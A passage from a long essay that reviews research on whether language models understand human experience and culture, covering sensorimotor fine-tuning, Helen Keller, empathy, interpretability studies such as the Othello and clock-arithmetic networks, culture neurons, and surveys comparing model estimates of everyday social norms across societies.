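If experience is only the usual route to understanding, other training should be able to make a model's representations more like a person's. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how strongly they experience words through each sense and each part of the body. They then compared how the model and people arranged a separate set of words by these features. The match rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model had gained no new sense. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved the match for English words, even on the movement features.

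When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead of on ratings, it got only slightly better at giving ratings. Training on ratings may therefore have taught it how to rate words more than what the words involve. Those ratings also came from people who had smelled the flowers, so the model still relied on experience at second hand.

Training on pictures is a more obvious route, but the results so far are disappointing. GPT-4 learned from images and GPT-3.5 did not. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage was largest on features connected with sight, but the two models differ in many other ways. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison between text-only models and versions of the same models with image training added. One of its 1,400 questions asks whether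 your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Image training raised scores by only 2.3 percentage points on average. The best of all the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, and people scored 86%.

Tests from 2026 suggest the same thing. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two text-only Qwen3 models with their image-trained counterparts, and the text-only model gave more human-like ratings in both pairs. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) used a task that is much easier as a picture than as a description. Standard image training taught models to use a picture when they had one, but it did not teach them to picture what they read, and they were not meaningfully better at the written version. An additional training method did improve results on text, so the problem may be how developers usually train models on images. The same comparison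 is impossible for the largest current models because they have no text-only counterparts.

Better results would not affect the claim about grief. A model might learn from a million photographs of funerals what mourners wear and how they stand, but nobody thinks looking at them is the same as losing someone.

### Helen Keller

*The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that people often cite Helen Keller as evidence that language is the best path to machine intelligence. Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and became a celebrated author. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), she describes how her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of her hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other until Keller understood that the movements named the water.

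Keller's story supports Harnad's account of language better than it supports learning from text alone. Keller felt the water, and Sullivan was there to correct her. She could also taste, smell and walk about, and she had seen and heard for her first year and a half. Once she had learned some words this way, she could learn a great deal more through language. She later wrote that she could understand how scarlet differs from crimson because she knew that an orange does not smell like a grapefruit. This goes much further than Hume's missing shade, since she was drawing on a different sense.

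Keller also describes learning the word "love". She had brought Sullivan some violets and asked whether love was the sweetness of flowers, then the warmth of the sun. Sullivan eventually compared it to the clouds, which nobody can touch, although everyone can feel the rain. Keller already loved people before she learned the word, whereas Turner's thirteen-year-old knows the word but lacks some of the experience. If models experience nothing, they have only the word and what people have written about it, and Keller's life gives no example of that.

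### Feeling with someone

People may be thinking of empathy when they say that a model cannot understand grief. Psychologists distinguish working out what another person feels from feeling something with her. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that truly understanding a grieving person means putting ourselves in her place, which requires some experience of what grief is like.

Having had an experience can also mislead someone about what others feel. A man who wanted to be left alone after his wife died may assume that his bereaved neighbour wants the same, and stay away when she would have liked company. If understanding the neighbour means knowing what would comfort her, a hospice nurse who has never lost anyone close may understand her better than he does, because the nurse has watched hundreds of families and knows how much they differ. A language model is somewhat like the nurse because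 it has read about many families, though it has never seen how a family reacted to something it did.

The nurse and the model may still be unable to give the neighbour something she wants. Chen and colleagues mention the "artificial empathy paradox", in which people value an expression of empathy less once they realise it came from an AI. The words have not changed, so their accuracy can't be the only reason people value them. The widow also learns from a letter of condolence that somebody else is sad about her husband. If nobody is sad, the letter loses part of its point, even if it describes her grief perfectly.

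### Understanding and suffering

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, and the most widely accepted basis for moral status is the capacity to suffer. Suffering doesn't require much understanding. A newborn baby can be in pain without understanding anything about hospitals, and a dog may pine for its dead owner without knowing what a funeral is.

If understanding can also exist without experience, neither is evidence of the other. Showing that a model understands Ghanaian funerals would not show that it can suffer, and it could feel nothing and still understand them. On this view, people worried about the welfare of models are arguing about the wrong question when they try to show that models understand, and so are people who dismiss the worry by denying that models understand.

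The conclusion changes for anyone who thinks, like Strawson, that all understanding is conscious, because they must treat evidence that a model understands as evidence that it has experiences. Even then, a conscious model might not suffer, since its experiences could be neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

If only those who have felt grief can understand it, we need to know whether models feel anything, and no accepted test exists. A model's description of grief is weak evidence because the model has read so many by grieving people. Looking inside the model doesn't settle the matter either. Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features in two Gemma 3 models that partly tracked people's ratings of words for emotion and other qualities. When they strengthened one such feature in the smaller model, the share of its answers that concerned inner states rose by 9.4 percentage points. On a model-based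 account, a feature like that could be part of understanding emotion, but the experiment gives no indication that the model felt any.

Chen and colleagues point out that trying to build a machine that understands through experience would raise the question of what people owe it. For example, if a company succeeded in making a companion that could share a widow's grief, it would have made something that grieves.

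## The view that models understand in part and in their own way

Some philosophers and computer scientists think LLMs already understand part of what they have read. One argument starts from Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use in the language. On this view, a person understands "condolence" if she can write a letter of condolence, notice when one is too cheerful, and explain to a child why a birthday card won't do. She doesn't need a particular picture or feeling in her mind. If a model can do these things for families it has never read about, it understands the word too.

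Wittgenstein imagined people who each have a box containing something they call a beetle, though nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might hold different things, or one might be empty, and people could still talk about beetles. A defender of models can similarly argue that how a model uses the word "grief" is what counts, whatever the model feels or doesn't feel.

But people do more with words than write them. Wittgenstein tied language to the shared activities of a form of life, and condolence also involves bringing food, lowering one's voice and sitting with the widow. A text-only model takes part in very little of that. The argument from use therefore supports the claim that a model understands condolence to the degree that it is competent at it, and it is more competent at writing the letter than at making the visit.

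A training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Millière and Buckner therefore reject, as the redescription fallacy, the sceptics' frequent reply that a model that writes a good letter is still only predicting words. Similarly, a student who learns French only to pass an exam can still use it to order dinner.

Rejecting the fallacy doesn't tell us what a model does instead. A model that produces plausible chess moves may have learned how chess works, or it may rely on similarities to thousands of game transcripts. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which. If they can work out from its internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, they have shown only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased this information and the network got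 worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had evidently been using the information.

### A bridge, a board and a clock

Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses its results to argue that LLMs can have three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the many descriptions of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and is updated when they change. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

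Their main example of conceptual understanding is the Golden Gate Bridge. Writers refer to it in many languages, by name or by descriptions such as "the orange bridge in San Francisco", and a network that treated these references as unrelated would predict text badly. At each layer, the network's state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the corresponding thing, such as the bridge.

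Networks seem to hold more features than they have neurons, the units that each produce one of the numbers. The features therefore overlap, and examining one neuron at a time does not reveal them. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the state as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. The nonzero numbers often correspond to things a person can recognise, although specialists still disagree about how reliable the method is.

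In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. The feature reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it represented something more specific than bridges or famous landmarks. It also affected what the model wrote. Asked about its physical form, Claude normally explained that it had none, but it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum.

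The best evidence for state-of-the-world understanding comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on such lists alone, without the rules or a picture of the board. It reliably produced legal moves, even after an opening the researchers had left out of the training games.

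To find out how, they trained probes, small separate programs that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes had an error rate of 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network's record was simpler than it had seemed. It marked discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and each of these was a direction, like the bridge. When either team edited the record by flipping or erasing a disc, the network produced moves that were legal on the edited board and illegal on the real one. So the network was using its record to choose moves, though Nanda's team found that it relied on the record less near the end of a game, perhaps because shortcuts were then good enough.

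Good predictions alone would not have established this, as the taxi networks show. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained them on journeys in New York and found that they gave good directions but implied an impossible street map, and did much worse when they had to take a detour. The Othello teams had asked whether a network contained a board and used it, while Vafa's team asked whether everything a network did was consistent with one possible city. A model might likewise keep track of who is mourning whom at one funeral, yet give advice about a hundred funerals that, taken together, no single society could follow.

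The example of principled understanding is a very small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. On that clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. They gave the network part of the addition table and no rule. It soon got those sums right but did poorly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its score on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%.

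The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and to combine the angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

where A is 55/113 of a full turn and B is 71/113. Together they make 126/113 of a turn, which ends at the same point on the circle as 13/113. The network then scores every possible answer by how close its angle comes to that point. One circle isn't precise enough, because 13 scores 1 and its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. The network therefore does the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores, and only the right answer does well on all five.

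The researchers could follow the two methods separately during training by disabling first this circuit and then everything except the circuit. The circuit formed while the network still relied on memorised sums. Training also penalised large weights, including those that stored the memorised sums, which gradually disappeared. The network had started out like LOOK-UP, the table of past observations, and ended up like EQUATION. But it had only one task, and we should not expect such a neat change in an LLM.

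### What the same methods have found about culture

Adilazuarda and colleagues found no study of culture up to 2024 that looked inside the models. A few have appeared since. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, searched for neurons that help models answer questions about daily life in 16 countries. They used questions about food, work and sport, and estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the right answer. They left out neurons that mattered just as much without the question, and neurons that only helped a model pick out the name of a country. Then they switched off the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, and tested six models on other topics. These are the scores for one of them, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3:

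| What the test covers | All neurons on | Culture neurons off | As many random neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education, family and holidays | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 25.0 |
| Cultural knowledge from 45 countries | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 25.0 |
| Etiquette | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| Survey answers about values | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 49.9 |
| General common sense | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 20.0 |

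The fall in the first row is good evidence that the model uses these neurons for more than the topics the researchers used to find them. The effects on etiquette and values were smaller, and in two of the six models the score for values did not fall at all. The neurons also aren't used only for culture. In Llama 3.1, switching them off cut the score for common sense from 77% to 52%, while switching off random neurons cut it only to 73%.

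Yamamoto and colleagues also found neurons that matter mainly for one country. Switching off the neurons for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most and, on average, answers about Spain second most. The pattern was less clear for etiquette. They found no sign of a general switch for cultural questions. The neuron that contributed most in Gemma helped with only 29% of the questions it was tested on, spread over many countries and topics.

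Researchers don't yet agree on where in a network culture neurons are. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, separated culture neurons from language neurons by how often they became active, and found the culture neurons mostly in the upper layers. Yamamoto and colleagues found theirs in the lower and middle layers. They could not reproduce the earlier result, and switching off the neurons the earlier method identified had almost no effect on the scores they measured.

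*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still apply a cultural norm they know when the prompt misstates it, using norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide. In Indonesia, for example, a host usually sets a wrapped present aside to open later. When the prompt named only the country, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 gave advice that fitted the norm in 58%, 63% and 75% of cases respectively. When the prompt also stated the opposite norm, such as that Indonesians open presents at once, the figures fell to 18%, 16% and 43%.

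Arif and colleagues then blocked the false sentence inside Llama and Gemma, so that attention could not carry it to the answer. Llama again gave the right advice on 89% of the questions it had answered correctly from the country alone, and Gemma on 86%. Blocking a sentence is close to deleting it, so this recovery isn't surprising by itself. A more informative finding is that true and false statements reached the answer through the same layers. The researchers also looked for an internal sign that the statement clashed with the country, but in Llama and Gemma this sign hardly predicted whether the model would follow the false norm. The right norm was available, but the models did little to check the statement against it.

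The way the prompt presented the false norm mattered more. When the prompt cited a guide to local customs, the models gave the right advice in only 5% to 8% of cases. When the user added a doubt about the norm, the figures rose to 43%, 60% and 91%. People defer to guidebooks too, and a tourist can reasonably trust one over her own vague memory, but a woman who grew up in Jakarta would object. Llama may understand the norm about presents on a model-based account, since it has the right representation, but on an ability-based account it understands the norm only as long as nobody contradicts the norm.

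Arif and colleagues trained the models to object to false norms. When given a false norm, the models then answered correctly more often, between 85% and 93% of the time, even for countries left out of the training. But they also followed true statements less often, and the researchers warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of her own community.

Naming the United States in a prompt changed the internal state of all three models less than naming any other country tested. This suggests the models already treat a prompt that mentions no country much like one that names the United States.

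### One concept in many languages

The bridge feature and a feature for eyes both responded to several languages, and the eyes feature also became active for the colon in a typed smiley face. Yamamoto and colleagues found their culture neurons with questions in English, yet switching them off also made answers worse in other languages. They cite evidence that a model converts a prompt in any language into a common form in its early layers, works on it in the middle layers and converts it back near the end. A common form is plainly useful for the concept of a bridge. It could be less useful for the concept of a funeral if it leaves out what distinguishes a Ghanaian funeral from a Japanese one, and none of these experiments tested whether it does.

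In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared languages by prompting GPT-4o instead of examining its internals. They had it write out everyday routines, such as an Indonesian breakfast, as chains of events, including what each person needs to do first, will probably do next and may cause others to do. They did this in English and in each country's own language, and two native speakers per country judged samples. The table gives the percentage of favourable judgements, with English first and the local language second.

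| Country | Statement is correct | Statement is specific to the country | Chain is coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87 / 85 | 81 / 59 | 70 / 60 |
| Egypt | 89 / 83 | 57 / 13 | 96 / 90 |
| Japan | 88 / 83 | 73 / 56 | 43 / 64 |
| Indonesia | 81 / 71 | 40 / 42 | 72 / 74 |

Tonga and colleagues conclude that models express cultural knowledge more accurately and coherently in English. Their figures support this for accuracy, but the chains about Japan and Indonesia were more coherent in the local language. The low figure for Egypt may also be partly due to the use of Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians read in newspapers but don't speak in everyday conversation.

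The routines are evidence that GPT-4o has learned what tends to follow what in daily life, not just a list of facts. But the experiment uses the model as an archive without examining its internal workings. MBZUAI's *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an account from the lead author's university, calls it an open question how the model encodes this knowledge.

The studies that look inside models cover very little so far. The models they examine have at most 27 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of DeepSeek's larger V4 model. Arif and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, and both teams used countries as proxies for cultures, which hides differences between regions, generations and families. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2025) proposes combining this kind of research with linguistic anthropology, but supports the proposal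 with an analysis of a single conversation with a chatbot. The experiments have covered facts and some norms, but none looked for anything inside a model that could distinguish an apology from an insult in the estranged brother's envelope.

### Principle and rote side by side

The most serious difficulty for Beckmann and Queloz's view, which they raise themselves, is that an LLM usually runs several mechanisms in parallel for the same task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that puts the total near 92 and others that work out its final digits, and together they give 95. When it completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway raises the probability of every sport, and another responds to his name and raises the probability of basketball in particular. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of an enormous committee whose members vary widely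 in expertise and mostly work alone.

Models are less likely to accept an argument that some apples are institutions, because all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, than an equally valid but more plausible argument about fruit. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content can override it. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a model used the logical principle, even if it has one.

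Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture of mechanisms weakens the case for trusting LLMs, because people try to explain as much as possible with as few principles as possible. That describes physics better than it describes manners. A grandmother probably relies on a few principles, many remembered occasions and some habits she can't explain. If she understands her family's customs, a mixture of mechanisms can't by itself show that a model doesn't understand them.

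Principles still help in new cases. Guests at a Japanese funeral avoid giving new banknotes because they should not seem to have prepared for the death, and they traditionally write on the envelope in pale ink for the same reason. Someone who understands this reason can often work out what to do in situations the etiquette guide doesn't cover. A circuit that connected customs through their shared reasons would be the cultural counterpart of the clock arithmetic, but the studies of cultural neurons and norms did not look for one.

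A different objection is that researchers can decode a structure from a system that understands nothing. The right software could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model, and nobody thinks the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello network stores its board in a simple form, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, and that editing this stored board changes the network's moves. The evidence about neighbouring squares is the weakest of the three, because Li's team found traces of the same pattern in a control with no trained network, so the method may produce some of it.

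The edits are much stronger evidence. They show that the network uses an internal representation of the board, but people can still disagree about whether that is understanding. Someone who thinks understanding consists in having and using the right representations has the evidence she needs, at least for Othello. The edits are no evidence either way for someone who thinks understanding requires experience, and Searle would say that he could carry out every step by hand without knowing that he was playing a game.

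### Philosophers who raised their standard

People also change their minds about what understanding requires as models improve. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 philosophy students and scholars from 2023 to 2025, though a few dropped out. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate people from machines. Eleven other philosophers, all with doctorates or professorships, wrote the human answers. The participants then rated the answers on a five-point scale they had designed, without knowing who or what had written them.

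| Year | Model | Average rating of the model | Average rating of the philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher than the philosophers on all six qualities that the participants had chosen, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). The study was small and reports no tests of statistical significance. Each philosopher answered only one question a year, for 40 yuan, so the answers may not have been their best efforts.

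In the interviews, one professor dismissed ChatGPT in 2023 as "a sophisticated parrot". A year later, most participants found such models useful as assistants. By 2025 they readily granted that the models were good at formal logic, but were more convinced than before that a model could not really philosophise. They said it had no life from which philosophical problems could arise and never questioned the terms of a question.

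In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, Weinberg (2026) quotes a later version of the study, which says that participants "sharpened the boundaries" around genuine philosophical thinking as they recognised the models' competence. He points out that they may have been defensively changing their criteria to exclude the models. The researchers' kinder interpretation is that the models made participants think harder about what philosophy is, and Weinberg suspects a little of both.

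There is a good case that the participants moved the goalposts. They had included depth and originality in their own scale, but when the model beat the philosophers on both, they defined real philosophy by other qualities. Some now required embodied experience, which no written answer could demonstrate. They took it for granted that the human writers had such experience, though the human answers didn't demonstrate it either.

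But people can also raise a standard because they have learned something. A teacher who discovers that pupils can pass her exam by memorising old papers is right to change it, because it didn't measure what she thought. She needs some evidence besides their success, though, or she could use the same excuse to fail anyone. One participant had such evidence. When he tried to show that a model's argument about free will led to absurdity, the model either repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. It failed to respond to his objection, and anyone can check whether a newer model fails in the same way.

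## How much of a culture wide reading conveys

Surveys give researchers a fixed standard for testing models as they improve. If forty Americans rate how appropriate it is to sing on a bus, their average is a reasonable estimate of what Americans think, and researchers can measure how close a model's prediction comes to it. Such ratings are also one of the few ways to measure knowledge of unwritten norms, which many anthropologists and sociologists think people learn by living among those who follow them.

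### Predicting the average American

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as crying or chewing gum, with 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview, to get 555 scenarios. In the human data, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, to estimate the average American rating for each scenario.

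GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average human ratings by 0.68 points on average, less than the ratings of any of the 555 participants did. With its estimates rounded to whole numbers, GPT-4.5 still came closer than 99.6% of participants. On the same measure, three models from later in 2025 came closer than 98.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 97.8% (GPT-5) and 96.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) of participants.

Some of the estimates were odd, though. The table shows five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst.

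| Scenario | Americans' average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |

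Strimling and colleagues suggest that Americans who rated "read in church" were thinking of hymns and scripture, whereas a low estimate would make sense for reading a novel during the sermon. Mumbling is usually a fault, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. Fiction may also show a lot of kissing in cinemas and rarely mention that it bothers the people sitting behind. These explanations are guesses, and the one about church doesn't fit GPT-5, whose estimate was too high. But the models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60 for each pair, so a second model doesn't provide an independent check.

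The claim that GPT-4.5 beat every participant needs more care, because the participants gave their own ratings while the model predicted the average. Suppose twenty people rate singing on a bus 3 and another twenty rate it 7. The average is 5, and each person's rating is two points away from it. A model that answers 5 therefore beats all forty people, even if each of them knows that opinion is divided.

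The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Each average had a typical standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 0.32 points and rested on about 40 ratings. The standard deviation, which measures how far apart the ratings themselves were, was therefore about

0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0 points.

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical participant's own rating would have been about 1.6 points from the average. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is much smaller, but a participant who had tried to guess the average might also have come much closer than 1.6 points.

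Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate how appropriate something is are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for kissing at the movies, where people have views of their own. The researchers agree that a future study should give people and models the same task. *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments* did this by treating models as survey respondents with their own judgements about what is common sense. Most of the models scored below the median person.

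The ranking is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.5 knew American norms better than Americans do. Its estimates were still accurate, accounting for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios. Much of that variation is easy to predict, since almost anyone can tell that fighting in church is worse than talking in the park, but predicting it requires knowing a good deal about how Americans expect one another to behave. GPT-4.5 acquired this knowledge without experiencing the situations itself. Strimling and colleagues credit language alone, although post-training had also exposed these models to human ratings.

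### Two ways to get societies wrong

The United States is an easy case, because so much online text comes from there. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies on 150 scenarios, again everyday behaviours in ordinary situations. For *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

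A model can misjudge how much societies differ or which ones are stricter. A toy example with three societies shows the difference between these errors. The ratings are for singing on a bus, on the survey's scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Flat, Shuffled and Typical are imaginary models.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Variation ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
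| Flat | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Typical | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The variation ratio is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey ratings. The three survey ratings differ from their average of 0 by −1, 0 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Dividing by one less than the number of societies gives 1, so the standard deviation is also 1. For Typical, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.42. Half of that is 0.21, and its square root is about 0.46. The variation ratio is therefore about 0.46, which means that Typical makes the societies look less than half as different as they are.

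The correlation ignores the overall size of the differences. It is 1 when the estimates rise and fall exactly in proportion to the survey values, around 0 when they show no such pattern, and negative when they tend to fall as the survey values rise. Flat puts the societies in the right order and at the right relative distances, but much too close together. Shuffled has exactly the right amount of difference but assigns it to the wrong societies. Someone who only wanted to know whether to sing on a bus in A or in C could rely on Flat but would be misled by Shuffled.

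### What four models made of ninety societies

Only Typical resembles the real models. The table gives the averages over all 150 scenarios, and an additional column shows how well each model's estimates tracked the ratings from scenario to scenario within a single society.

| Model | Variation ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios, within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
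| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column helps explain why models look so good when tested only on American norms. Talking is more acceptable than shouting nearly everywhere, so a model could do quite well within each of the 90 societies by giving the same list for all of them. The other columns measure what such a list would leave out. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5, so newer versions don't seem to close these gaps automatically, though the two models ran with different reasoning settings.

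Within a society, the models spread the scenarios out 33% to 58% more widely than the respondents did, so they weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. They exaggerated the difference between good and bad behaviour and shrank the difference between societies. Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents, which favours the models for the same reason as before. Even so, the models beat only 46% to 82% of a society's respondents on average, and GPT-5.4 beat 2% in the society where it did worst.

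All four models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues had asked respondents what someone who disapproved of a scenario would object to, and the models were most accurate on behaviours for which vulgarity was a common answer. The researchers suggest that writers discuss cultural differences over such behaviours more openly. Guidebook writers will warn readers about kissing in the street, but they probably won't compare how people in two countries feel about reading a newspaper at the dinner table. This explanation is provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

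Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow an unusually clean comparison because respondents in both countries filled in the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain their different answers. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much each model's estimated difference between the two countries grew for every point of difference in the survey. A model that recovered the differences in full would score 1. The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 with English prompts and between −0.19 and 0.06 with Arabic prompts, so they recovered little or none of the differences. The comparison leaves out kissing, one of the behaviours that models handle best, because the researchers didn't ask about it in Saudi Arabia. The other behaviours would still matter to an Algerian asking for advice about Riyadh.

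The models also had difficulty estimating change over time. A survey about twenty years earlier had covered 26 of the societies, and the researchers asked the models to estimate ratings for that period. The researchers excluded ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones because the reason these had become more acceptable was obvious. On the rest, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude got the direction of change right 45% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Gemini was right 62% of the time. This result fits Weatherby's suspicion that models favour present-day usage, although the two surveys also differed in whom they sampled.

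Finally, Eriksson and colleagues left the name of the society out of the prompt. Three of the four models then gave estimates closer to their estimates for the United States than to those for any other country. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. Similarly, Arif and colleagues found that naming the United States changed the internal state of smaller models least. But the models were falling back on their own picture of America, and their estimates were not especially close to what Americans had told the survey. When the estimates were compared with each society's survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model.

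*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found a related bias in moral values, with models overestimating the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimating those of others.

### Who answered the survey

The respondents in the 90 societies were 28 years old on average and about 70% were students, so they were not typical of their countries. If students disagree with their parents about singing on buses, a model could be right about the country as a whole and still score badly.

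When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, its correlation with the students' ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. On three questions about values, including belief in God, the survey's averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys. The researchers also estimated how much of the gap came from the small number of ratings behind each average, typically about 54. Correcting for this raised the variation ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54. Correcting for both this and the models' inconsistent answers raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

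These checks make it unlikely that the sample explains all of the results. But they don't show that a grandmother in Algiers would give the same ratings as the students, and she may have more influence over how people behave at her table.

The differences between societies seem regular enough to learn. *Same flavours, different taste buds*, by several of the same researchers, predicts norms from three things: how much moral concern a behaviour arouses, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive a society is to each type. The theory accounts for 88% of the variation in the 150 norms across the 90 societies, though that figure probably includes a lot of variation between scenarios, which models already handle well. But if a society's norms do follow from a few sensitivities, someone who knew those could work out a rating she had never been told. On a model-based account, grasping this kind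 of principle would count as understanding, and the four models either haven't learned it or don't apply it.

### Riddles and local facts

The norm studies show where models go wrong but not why. Two collections of questions about local knowledge help explain why, because they make it possible to vary the language, translate the questions and let models search for the answers.

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,191 original riddles from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country, such as Spanish speakers in Cuba. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The solver has to know that Germans write the day before the month, so 9/11 can mean 9 November, the date the Berlin Wall fell, and that Germans call this date *Schicksalstag*, or day of fate. One model answered with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another gave the date instead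 of its name.

Native speakers marked more than half of the answers. A computer that accepted only the expected wording would have missed about 47% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79.4% of the riddles, GPT-5.5 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 66.0%. No model solved more than 22% of the riddles from speakers of Lumasaba in Uganda or Mongondow in Indonesia. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that was not in the main test, got 88.3% of the answers right when the researchers turned riddles into crosswords, but that test left out several languages, and a crossword also gives the length of each answer and some of its letters.

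A low score doesn't mean that everyone in eastern Uganda would have done better. Most communities had only one or two writers. Another native speaker had to confirm that each riddle was solvable, but some riddles depend on knowledge from one region or generation. Nearly half of the writers who answered a later questionnaire had tried their riddles on AI tools to judge the difficulty, which probably made the collection harder for models than for people.

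*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more factual approach. It has 1,064 questions in 11 languages, written from local sources, each with one short answer that anyone can check. Of 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro again did best, with 68.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6. Scores varied greatly by language, and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, got 68.9 in French and 11.3 in Chinese.

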